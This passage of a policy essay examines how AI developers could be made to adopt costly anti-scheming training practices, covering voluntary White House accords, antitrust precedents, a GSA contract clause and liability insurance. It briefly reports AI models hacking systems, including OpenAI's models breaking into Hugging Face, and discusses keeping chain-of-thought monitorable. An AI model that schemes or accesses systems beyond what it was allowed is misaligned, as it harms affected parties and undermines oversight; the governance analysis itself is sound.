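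Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. In the two-developer model, F is therefore zero apart from whatever a company loses by displeasing the president, which may matter to companies that depend on federal contracts and export licences. The signatories included a line about turning the steps into law over time, and Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start.

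Two earlier sets of voluntary commitments suggest what to expect. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more joined later. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on public evidence in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was a little over 50%, although OpenAI scored 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, but a rival deciding whether to reciprocate would have had no public evidence of it.

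At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. By METR's count, twelve companies had published a framework in 2025. The promise to hold back a model was unconditional as written, but each company set its own thresholds and could move them. Anthropic signed, and its later refusal to bind itself unilaterally is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise.

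In both cases companies were better at publishing documents than at accepting costs that outsiders could verify.

### From signatures to deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. Trump had promised to appoint someone to oversee it, and a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, took on the job under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

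*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable that the task force and the six companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

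By the first week of December, more than two months after the signing, the companies had agreed on when to begin, but none of the deadlines had arrived. The agreement still went further than the September accord. A date gives every company the same starting point, which Anthropic's conditional commitments do not, and on 1 January anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor.

Oddly, though, companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. The standards are also internal, so one company could require that no grader sees the chain of thought while another leaves the subject out, and both could pass their audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical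 systems in unexpected ways". This requirement reflects the summer's hacking incidents, and a company could meet it by improving its network security without changing how it trains its models.

The auditors will report to a committee of the audited company's own board. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors requires strong evidence about them, which it will still lack unless the companies publish the findings or share them with one another. Competitors who share such information have to consider antitrust law.

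## Antitrust law and agreements among developers: the car makers' smog case

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Scientists had linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the early 1950s, and the companies had responded with a joint research programme. A 1955 agreement let each company use the others' pollution-control patents royalty-free. The industry presented this as a public service that would quickly bring any good device to every car.

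The department argued that the arrangement had slowed progress, because a company that had to share any better device it invented had little to gain from being first. The complaint also alleged that the companies had coordinated when to install controls. In 1964, for instance, they allegedly agreed to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. California then approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the car makers found that they could install controls on their 1966 models.

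The legal theory was that companies compete to make cleaner cars just as they compete on price, and that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids them to suppress either kind of competition. The case never went to trial. In autumn 1969 the companies accepted a court order, known as a consent decree, without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, required them to license existing patents to anyone for free, and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information, which also made honest joint research harder.

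In July 2021 the European Commission punished the German car makers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group for similar conduct. They had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger tank allows more cleaning between refills but takes up space in the car. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies coordinated their tank sizes and refill ranges, and made clear to one another whether any of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. The case was separate from Volkswagen's use of test-cheating software.

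EU law expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and this was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel on that ground alone, without price fixing or division of markets. It fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, after a 20% reduction because the case was new. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tank, quality standards for the fluid and joint development of dosing software.

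### Why safety is a weak defence in American law

Both groups of car makers agreed to do less for public health, whereas AI developers who agreed to give up recurrent depth would be doing more for safety. But the developers would also be agreeing not to compete on something their customers value, which is what American courts mainly care about.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts usually judge them by one of two tests. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are normally illegal per se, so a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the court will not consider any justification for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example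 by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

A safety motive fits badly into this test. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites the 1978 Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and did not ask whether the society was right about the danger. It called the society's defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A developer that says competition over capabilities is making AI dangerous would be offering almost the same defence.

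The developer's lawyers would probably argue that the practice improves the product. A bank might want a model whose reasoning its staff can check, but it cannot see how a developer trained the model. A common standard would let the bank buy with more confidence, which could enlarge the market. This argument is respectable for harm that a scheming model might do to the developer's customers. It is much weaker for harm to everyone else, and that harm is the main reason for wanting developers to bear the cost.

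Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. Some antitrust experts would consider that a mistake. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them whether developers need special protection to coordinate on safety. One replied that the 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing lost competition against other benefits, and that letting them do so for safety would invite them to do the same for any fashionable social goal.

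In 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions targets than the federal government planned to require. Within weeks, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the agreement. It closed the investigation five months later without taking action.

### Europe has a way to count public benefits

EU law has the same basic ban but adds a general exception. Competitors may restrict competition if their agreement brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

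The Commission applied this exception in 1999 to an agreement among makers of washing machines. Companies with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making their least efficient models, which included some of the cheapest. The Commission approved the agreement because buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills, and because it valued the environmental benefit to society at more than seven times the increase in purchase costs.

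The Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets, farmers and processors to sell only chicken that met a higher welfare standard, because it would leave consumers worse off. In 2015 the authority estimated that the plan would add €1.46 to the cost of a kilogram of chicken breast, but that consumers were willing to pay only €0.82 extra for the higher standard, so they would lose €0.64 on every kilogram.

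An agreement against scheming could fail in the same way. Most of its benefit would be a slightly smaller chance of disaster for everyone, and a customer who wants a fast coding assistant may be willing to pay very little for that. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors help somewhat, because they allow a benefit to society to count when the customers who pay are largely among those who benefit. An AI system with a billion users would meet that condition more easily than one sold to a few hundred banks.

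The guidelines also offer an easier route for sustainability standards. The process must be open, participation must be voluntary, and companies must remain free to exceed the standard. The standard must also either not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or cover participants with no more than 20% of the market. A costly rule agreed by the leading AI developers would probably meet neither condition, so they would have to satisfy the general exception instead. It is also unclear whether preventing loss of control over AI would qualify, because the Commission wrote this part of the guidelines mainly with environmental and social goals in mind.

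In *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Constantin (2026) notes that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for the kind of waiver that Anthropic's chief executive wants in the United States. Companies in the EU must assess for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law, although the Commission sometimes gives informal guidance on new questions.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

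Sharing safety research carries the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI told Anthropic how it had discovered that a grader was reading its models' reasoning, the two companies could still compete on everything they sell. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) compares such exchanges to sharing information about cyberattacks. US agencies said in 2014 that this information was usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects most joint testing and sharing of incident reports to be lawful under the rule of reason.

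The antitrust danger is that a developer that lets a rival test an unreleased model may also reveal what it is about to sell and when. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, already protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government can limit its liability to the plaintiffs' actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. Suppose a court found that an agreement had made 20 million subscriptions, at $20 a month, worth 5% less for a year. The loss would be $240 million and the usual award $720 million, and the plaintiffs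 could collect all of it from any one of the companies. If the venture had notified the government, it would owe only the $240 million.

But Felstead points out that the guarantee that the rule of reason will apply covers people who make or carry out a contract. Two researchers at rival companies who discuss a worrying result by email may not have a contract, so the guarantee may not cover them. The smog case also shows that sharing becomes suspect when it comes with an understanding that no company will get ahead of the others.

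Adopting a common test is a little riskier, because a test can shut competitors out. Developers could agree on a way to measure monitorability and publish their scores, while each remained free to release a model with a poor score. Congress extended the research law to standards bodies in 2004, but only to those with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. It is unclear whether the Frontier Model Forum would qualify. The limit on damages also protects only the standards body, so competing companies that take part in its work can still owe three times the losses.

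Congress had reason to be careful. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel pipe makers argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but a jury found that they had unreasonably restrained trade, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let the verdict against one of them, Allied Tube, stand. A monitorability test could also shut out competitors if only companies with very large computing budgets could afford to pass it.

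The antitrust risk is much higher if developers promise one another not to use a training method or design. An agreement to avoid recurrent depth would let each company sell as many models as it liked, so a court might not treat it as a limit on output and might apply the rule of reason. But a plaintiff would argue that the companies had agreed to keep cheaper and more capable models off the market. In Europe, the 2021 decision would be an unfavorable precedent because it also concerned an agreement about technology. The American research law would offer little protection, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint venture.

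Developers could reduce the antitrust risk of this kind of agreement by turning it into a public standard. Any company could certify a model that met the standard and still sell models that did not. Customers would then decide how much readable reasoning was worth to them. But a developer could abandon the standard as soon as a rival moved ahead, so developers would have much less assurance that their competitors would keep following it.

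### Agreeing to delay models

An agreement to delay models is the riskiest of the four. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe one in their 2023 proposal, *Coordinated pausing*. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too. The developers then investigate the capability, add safeguards, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

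Alaga and Schuett suggest four ways to organise this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have models tested, report failures to one another and pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
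| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that requires the pause | None |

Felstead worries most that the features that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove a conspiracy. Firm promises, outside verification and penalties for defecting are all evidence of an agreement among competitors.

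The legality of commitments such as Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety measures is less certain. A company can publish its own policy, and courts do not infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. But if one company announces that it will act provided that others do the same, and the others publicly accept, the exchange starts to look like an offer and an acceptance.

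Four consumers made this argument in a lawsuit on 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development and other chief executives agreed. The consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They also claim that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want three times their losses and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

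The complaint, which doesn't say that the safety concerns are fake, relies on the companies' own words rather than leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this as proof of intent.

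It may be difficult to show what the companies agreed to, and their pledges may be easier to defend in court because they are vague. The White House Accord that some of the companies signed later that month gives them little legal protection because it is voluntary. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that said federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to raise prices.

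### The guidelines inquiry and a bill in Congress

For 24 years, companies could consult official guidelines on how the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judged cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would normally leave alone, such as those with no more than 20% of the market, or joint research that competed with at least three independent research efforts. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and offered no replacement.

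On 23 February 2026 the DOJ and FTC opened a public inquiry into new guidance on business collaborations. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes restoring the safety zone for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and adding a 25% zone for research like the one in the EU. This would help many companies but probably not the leading AI developers, whose combined share would be too large.

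The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favours free markets, asks for a safe harbour specifically for AI safety and security. It endorses a list of exclusions by former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott, which begins with bare agreements on price or output. Joint research and common tests would easily qualify for such a safe harbour, but a promise to delay models might not.

The antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI when Just Security published *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, after a bill on the subject reached Congress in July. In mid-November most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, but many still wanted guidance. New guidelines would offer limited protection, because consumers and state governments could still sue. A company can ask the Justice Department for a letter about a specific plan, but a reply often takes months.

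The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which one senator and one representative from each party introduced on 23 July, would go further. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to address six kinds of risk. One is a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, which covers much of what people fear from scheming. The bill would also protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI if the companies notified the Justice Department beforehand.

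To use this protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk, which could be difficult if it also saved money by delaying a model. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse. It is also unclear whether a lasting promise not to use recurrent depth would count as a delay. The article was written by people who support the bill and helped to shape it, so its claim that companies could hardly abuse the bill deserves some caution.

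Felstead instead suggests amending the research law to cover pauses that have specific safety triggers, a time limit and outside review. Courts would then judge such a pause under the rule of reason, but it would not be automatically lawful, and the companies would still have to overcome the 1978 decision about engineers.

### Real obstacle or convenient excuse?

Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. A researcher who wants to warn a rival about a flaw may need a long legal review. Many will not bother, and the loss is hard to see because those conversations never happen.

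The best evidence that this caution is sincere, and not an excuse to ignore safety, is that it has also limited the companies' cooperation on a subject where cooperating would protect their profits. Chinese developers have been training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been very careful even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

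Critics say the companies are asking for far more than they need. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, but Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration after companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

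This suspicion has a good historical basis, since the car makers also described their patent agreement as cooperation for the public good. An exemption for safety would benefit the largest companies most, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay made a model safer or merely spared its developer the cost of keeping up.

Existing law may also allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can already use several established routes. Altman's remark supports this view, because a company that believed the law forbade all useful cooperation would be unlikely to announce that it was going ahead. The lawsuit that followed shows that developers do risk being sued, but anyone can file a complaint, and this one concerns a slowdown, not shared research.

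Antitrust law also doesn't explain why developers have done so little alone. A company doesn't need its rivals' consent to keep graders from seeing its models' reasoning, publish its training practices or admit inspectors. The law becomes a serious obstacle when a practice is so costly that no developer will adopt it without a binding promise from the others. Guidelines would not remove that obstacle, but a legal requirement would. A government can also require the practice in its contracts as a customer, because developers that each accept the same terms are making agreements with the government, not with one another.

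## Government purchasing: the US contract clause for language models

The conditions a government attaches to its purchases sometimes change what everyone else buys. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which limited the power a machine used while idle. The feature was cheap, so manufacturers built it into their ordinary models. Federal security rules for cloud computing, by contrast, led Amazon and Microsoft to set up separate services for government customers and keep selling their commercial ones.

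An AI developer faces the same choice between making a separate government version and changing the product for everyone, and it can also decline the sale. A separate version is cheap if it needs only different instructions or a little extra training at the end, and Anthropic already sells one model with two sets of safeguards. But a developer that filtered its pretraining data or gave up recurrent depth for a single customer would have to train a second frontier model. For practices like these, it will probably either change the product for everyone or decline the sale.

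### Federal guidance on "unbiased AI"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 writing conditions for language models. It was responding to an executive order, not trying to prevent scheming. President Trump signed the order in July 2025 to stop agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas". The order set out two "unbiased AI principles": a model should be truthful about facts and politically neutral.

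In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to send feedback, and model or system cards that include "summaries of the training process", according to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies may also ask about pretraining and later training, including anything the developer did that affects factual accuracy, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025).

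Federal buyers can already ask how a developer trained a model, but a supplier could probably meet the minimum with a passage like OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets". The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that OMB also advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, and exempted national security systems. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies need not apply the requirements to free, open-source models, though they should check such models before using them. Lawfare criticised the guidance for giving existing contracts "a free pass" and for leaving unclear how a language model should determine whether an analysis is accurate.

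### How the clause changed

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It released a revision in June, with comments due by 3 August, and issued the final text at the end of September.

| | March draft | June revision | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the supplier must develop the model | "Commercial efforts" to develop and monitor it in line with the unbiased AI principles | A firm duty to do so, and no embedding of partisan judgements through training data or fine-tuning | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure it for accuracy and objectivity |
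| What the supplier must disclose on request | Existing documents on how the system makes decisions, its known biases and the supplier's tests for bias | Similar documents, but no source code, model weights or trade secrets | Documents and testing methods tied to the principles, though the clause no longer lists them |
| What a breach can cost | Suspension, and the cost of removing the system if the government ends the contract | The same, but only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a cap for each contract | Suspension at any time, and removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order |

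Several provisions of the March draft would be useful against scheming. The government could test the deployed system at any time, with benchmarks it would not have to reveal. Suppliers would have to report any change that weakened a model's safeguards within seven days of identifying it. They would also have to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one.

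The March draft also required a system that reasoned through a problem to summarise its intermediate steps, either for the user or in an audit trail. This is much weaker than a requirement for readable reasoning, because a model that did most of its reasoning without text could still produce a summary.

In *AI for Government* (2026), the law firm Crowell advised suppliers to consider whether how they had trained their existing models would break the rules, and whether they could fix this without building a new model. The June revision made the link to training explicit by banning the embedding of ideological judgements through "training data selection, fine-tuning" and other methods, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Suppliers would also have had to give 30 days' notice of any training change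 they made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

GSA received more than 75 comments. Many suppliers objected that they resell or adapt someone else's model and have no control over its training. The Coalition, which represents federal contractors, said that its members often cannot see a model's architecture or training data, and that large developers sell on standard terms and don't certify compliance for individual customers. Palantir, a supplier of data software to the government, called on GSA to withdraw the rule. Some companies warned that they might look for government work outside GSA, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

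The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate directly with frontier developers and publish a list of those it accepts. This approach would suit any condition on training, since only the developer can meet such a condition.

The final clause is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and said they showed how unworkable the requirement had been (*‘Hallelujah’*, Will, 2026). But the government kept the right to test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

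The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. Suppliers must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop or run such a model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November. As of late November, the formal rulemaking was still to come, and GSA can withdraw the clause until that happens.

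The clause still includes the word "train", so a federal contract can now set goals for a supplier's training. But within four months GSA weakened the firm duty to "reasonable efforts", even though most developers could have met the original requirement at modest cost. Suppliers would presumably resist more strongly if a condition made their models slower or less capable.

### A condition against scheming

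A contract could borrow much of this structure for a different purpose. For example:

> The Contractor must not reward or penalise a model in training for what a monitor finds in its chain of thought, and must report any accidental breach within seven days of discovering it. The Contractor must let a Government-approved inspector examine samples of what its graders received. Before replacing a model, the Contractor must run the Government's monitorability tests on the old and new versions and share the results.

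The requirement is specific enough for an inspector to judge, and it allows Bakker and Anwar's method of rewarding informative reasoning. It would not prohibit recurrent depth or prevent indirect pressure on the chain of thought. The tests in the last sentence might reveal the effects of both, but the government would then have to decide whether to accept the new model.

Verification is harder. GSA has the right to test the deployed model, but those tests would not show what a grader saw during training months earlier. An inspector could examine the training records, but contracting officers are not experts in machine learning and would need help from a technical agency or an outside evaluator.

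A contract does have one advantage over a voluntary promise, because the False Claims Act penalizes companies that knowingly lie to get paid by the government. They can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who brings a successful case receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Few outsiders can see what happens in a training run, so rewarding insiders who report a false certification could be more useful than another round of tests.

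The developer would bear the cost unless the government agreed to a higher price. Hiding the chain of thought from graders is fairly cheap, and the inspections would mostly take staff time. A developer that refused the condition would lose its federal sales, and one that signed and then broke it would face suspension and, under the present cap, up to $2.5 million in removal costs on a $10 million order. These penalties might justify careful record-keeping, but they would hardly affect which architecture a developer chose.

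### What a federal contract is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon spent the full amount, it would average $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion annual revenue rate Anthropic announced in February 2026.

If half of the $100 million is profit, losing the contract would cost Anthropic $50 million a year. On financial grounds alone, it should refuse any condition that costs more than that. If the condition applies to the product it sells to all customers, the limit is about 0.36% of its total revenue.

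The same calculation works for a more expensive practice, giving up recurrent depth. If Anthropic spends half its revenue on computing, and this practice would raise that bill by 20%, the extra cost is $1.4 billion a year, or 28 times the profit from the contract. At the same profit margin, the government would have to buy $2.8 billion worth of AI a year, a fifth of the company's revenue, before compliance paid for itself. The profit margin and the computing share are invented, and the calculation leaves out Anthropic's sales to other agencies. But the company's total revenue has grown a great deal since February, which makes a contract of this size matter even less.

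Developers seem to value government customers for more than the money. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, under a GSA programme called OneGov. FedScoop reported in summer 2026 that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini under OneGov deals that were about to expire. A developer might accept a low price because it hopes for larger contracts later, or because government approval reassures banks and hospitals. These motives give the government more influence than its spending alone would. But if a contract is worth only $1, damages of three times the government's loss would do little to deter a developer from lying about training.

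### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the largest dispute over AI purchasing so far, the supplier wanted more restrictions than the customer did. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can also keep its products out of defence contractors' government work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the government.

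GSA released its first draft a week later, "following the government's very public breakup with Anthropic", in the words of Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft would have given agencies a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model. In June it replaced the broad licence with one limited to the work described in each contract, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

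Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations in separate courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

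In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was willing to lose a contract worth less than 1% of its revenue, and it held out even when the government threatened much more than that contract. But the Pentagon didn't need Anthropic to give in, because it could buy from Anthropic's rivals. If every leading developer refused an anti-scheming condition, a government would have to either drop the condition or use worse models.

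The case also shows that the value of a purchase condition depends on the buyer's priorities. A government could use its purchasing power to make a developer keep its models' reasoning readable, or to make it remove a safeguard. If the officials who write the contracts care mainly about political neutrality or freedom of use, suppliers will adapt to those priorities, which the next administration may reverse.

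### Would other buyers help?

Defence and intelligence agencies have their own reasons to avoid models that scheme. Even a general who wants no restrictions on military use of a model needs it to follow orders and report honestly on what it has done. An anti-scheming condition would therefore not have to repeat the argument over Anthropic's limits. GSA has already shown some interest in hidden influence. With the June revision, it asked for comments on whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control of a supplier, under which changes to a model could "covertly affect" government data or decisions.

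If a supplier's influence over a model is a security risk, the government has grounds to ask how the supplier trained it. This is probably the best argument for using procurement, and the appeals court's reasoning may support it. But officials might look only for sabotage by foreign states or uncooperative companies, and overlook goals that nobody intended the model to have. They might also respond by training models to be more obedient, which would not necessarily make the models more honest.

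Large private customers could add to the pressure by copying federal terms. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that they borrow the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice of a new model with access to it and the right to test it. Zava warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power, and gives priority to rights that the buyer can test. That advice makes sense for a private company, but it favours terms about the finished model. A private customer such as a bank would have to rely on an inspector the government had already sent to check compliance with a rule about training.

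Several governments could buy on the same terms. If ten of them each spent $100 million a year with a developer that had $14 billion in revenue, they would provide about 7% of that revenue. At a 50% profit margin, the developer could accept a condition that cost up to 3.6% of its revenue, ten times the limit for a single contract. That could cover inspections, extra testing and perhaps some loss of efficiency, but not the 20% rise in computing costs in the earlier example.

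The governments would first have to agree on what to require, which the June draft suggests could be difficult. Its notice rule treated training changes made for foreign governments as something for American officials to watch. The rule covered foreign laws, regulations and policies, so a developer that changed its training to comply with European law would have had to warn its American customers 30 days in advance. The rule might not have applied to changes made to satisfy a European buyer's contract.

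## Liability and insurance for rare catastrophic failures

Insurance, like government purchasing, can give developers a financial reason to be careful. If developers are liable for the harm their models cause and insure against that liability, a training practice that makes disaster less likely should also lower their premiums. They would then adopt the practice without being ordered to whenever the savings exceeded its cost.

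Insurance can push developers toward safer training only if the law makes them liable for catastrophic failures and they buy cover rather than bear the risk themselves. Insurers also have to know which training choices lower the risk, and set their prices or conditions to match.

### Who is liable

Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove negligence, meaning that a company took too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that in practice this means comparing the company's behaviour with the best practices of its industry. As long as every frontier developer trains its models in much the same way, a victim will struggle to show that one of them was careless. But if most of them gave up recurrent depth, a developer that still used it would be easier to sue, so an industry norm could gain some legal force without any new law.

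Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing very hazardous chemicals. Strict liability suits training choices better than negligence does, because victims don't have to prove anything about training records they have never seen. They still have to show who caused the harm. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute, in which a business blames the developer of its AI agent and the developer says the business set the agent up wrongly.

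Developers also limit their liability by contract. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that spends $1 million a year on OpenAI's models could recover at most $1 million, unless its claim fell under an exception such as the one for intellectual property.

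Third parties have not signed such terms, but they may also find it hard to collect compensation. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the community's defences. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed to this.

### A bargain the developer turns down

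Suppose an anti-scheming practice costs a developer $200 million a year and halves the yearly chance that one of the developer's models causes a $1 trillion loss, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected benefit to society is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is five times the practice's cost.

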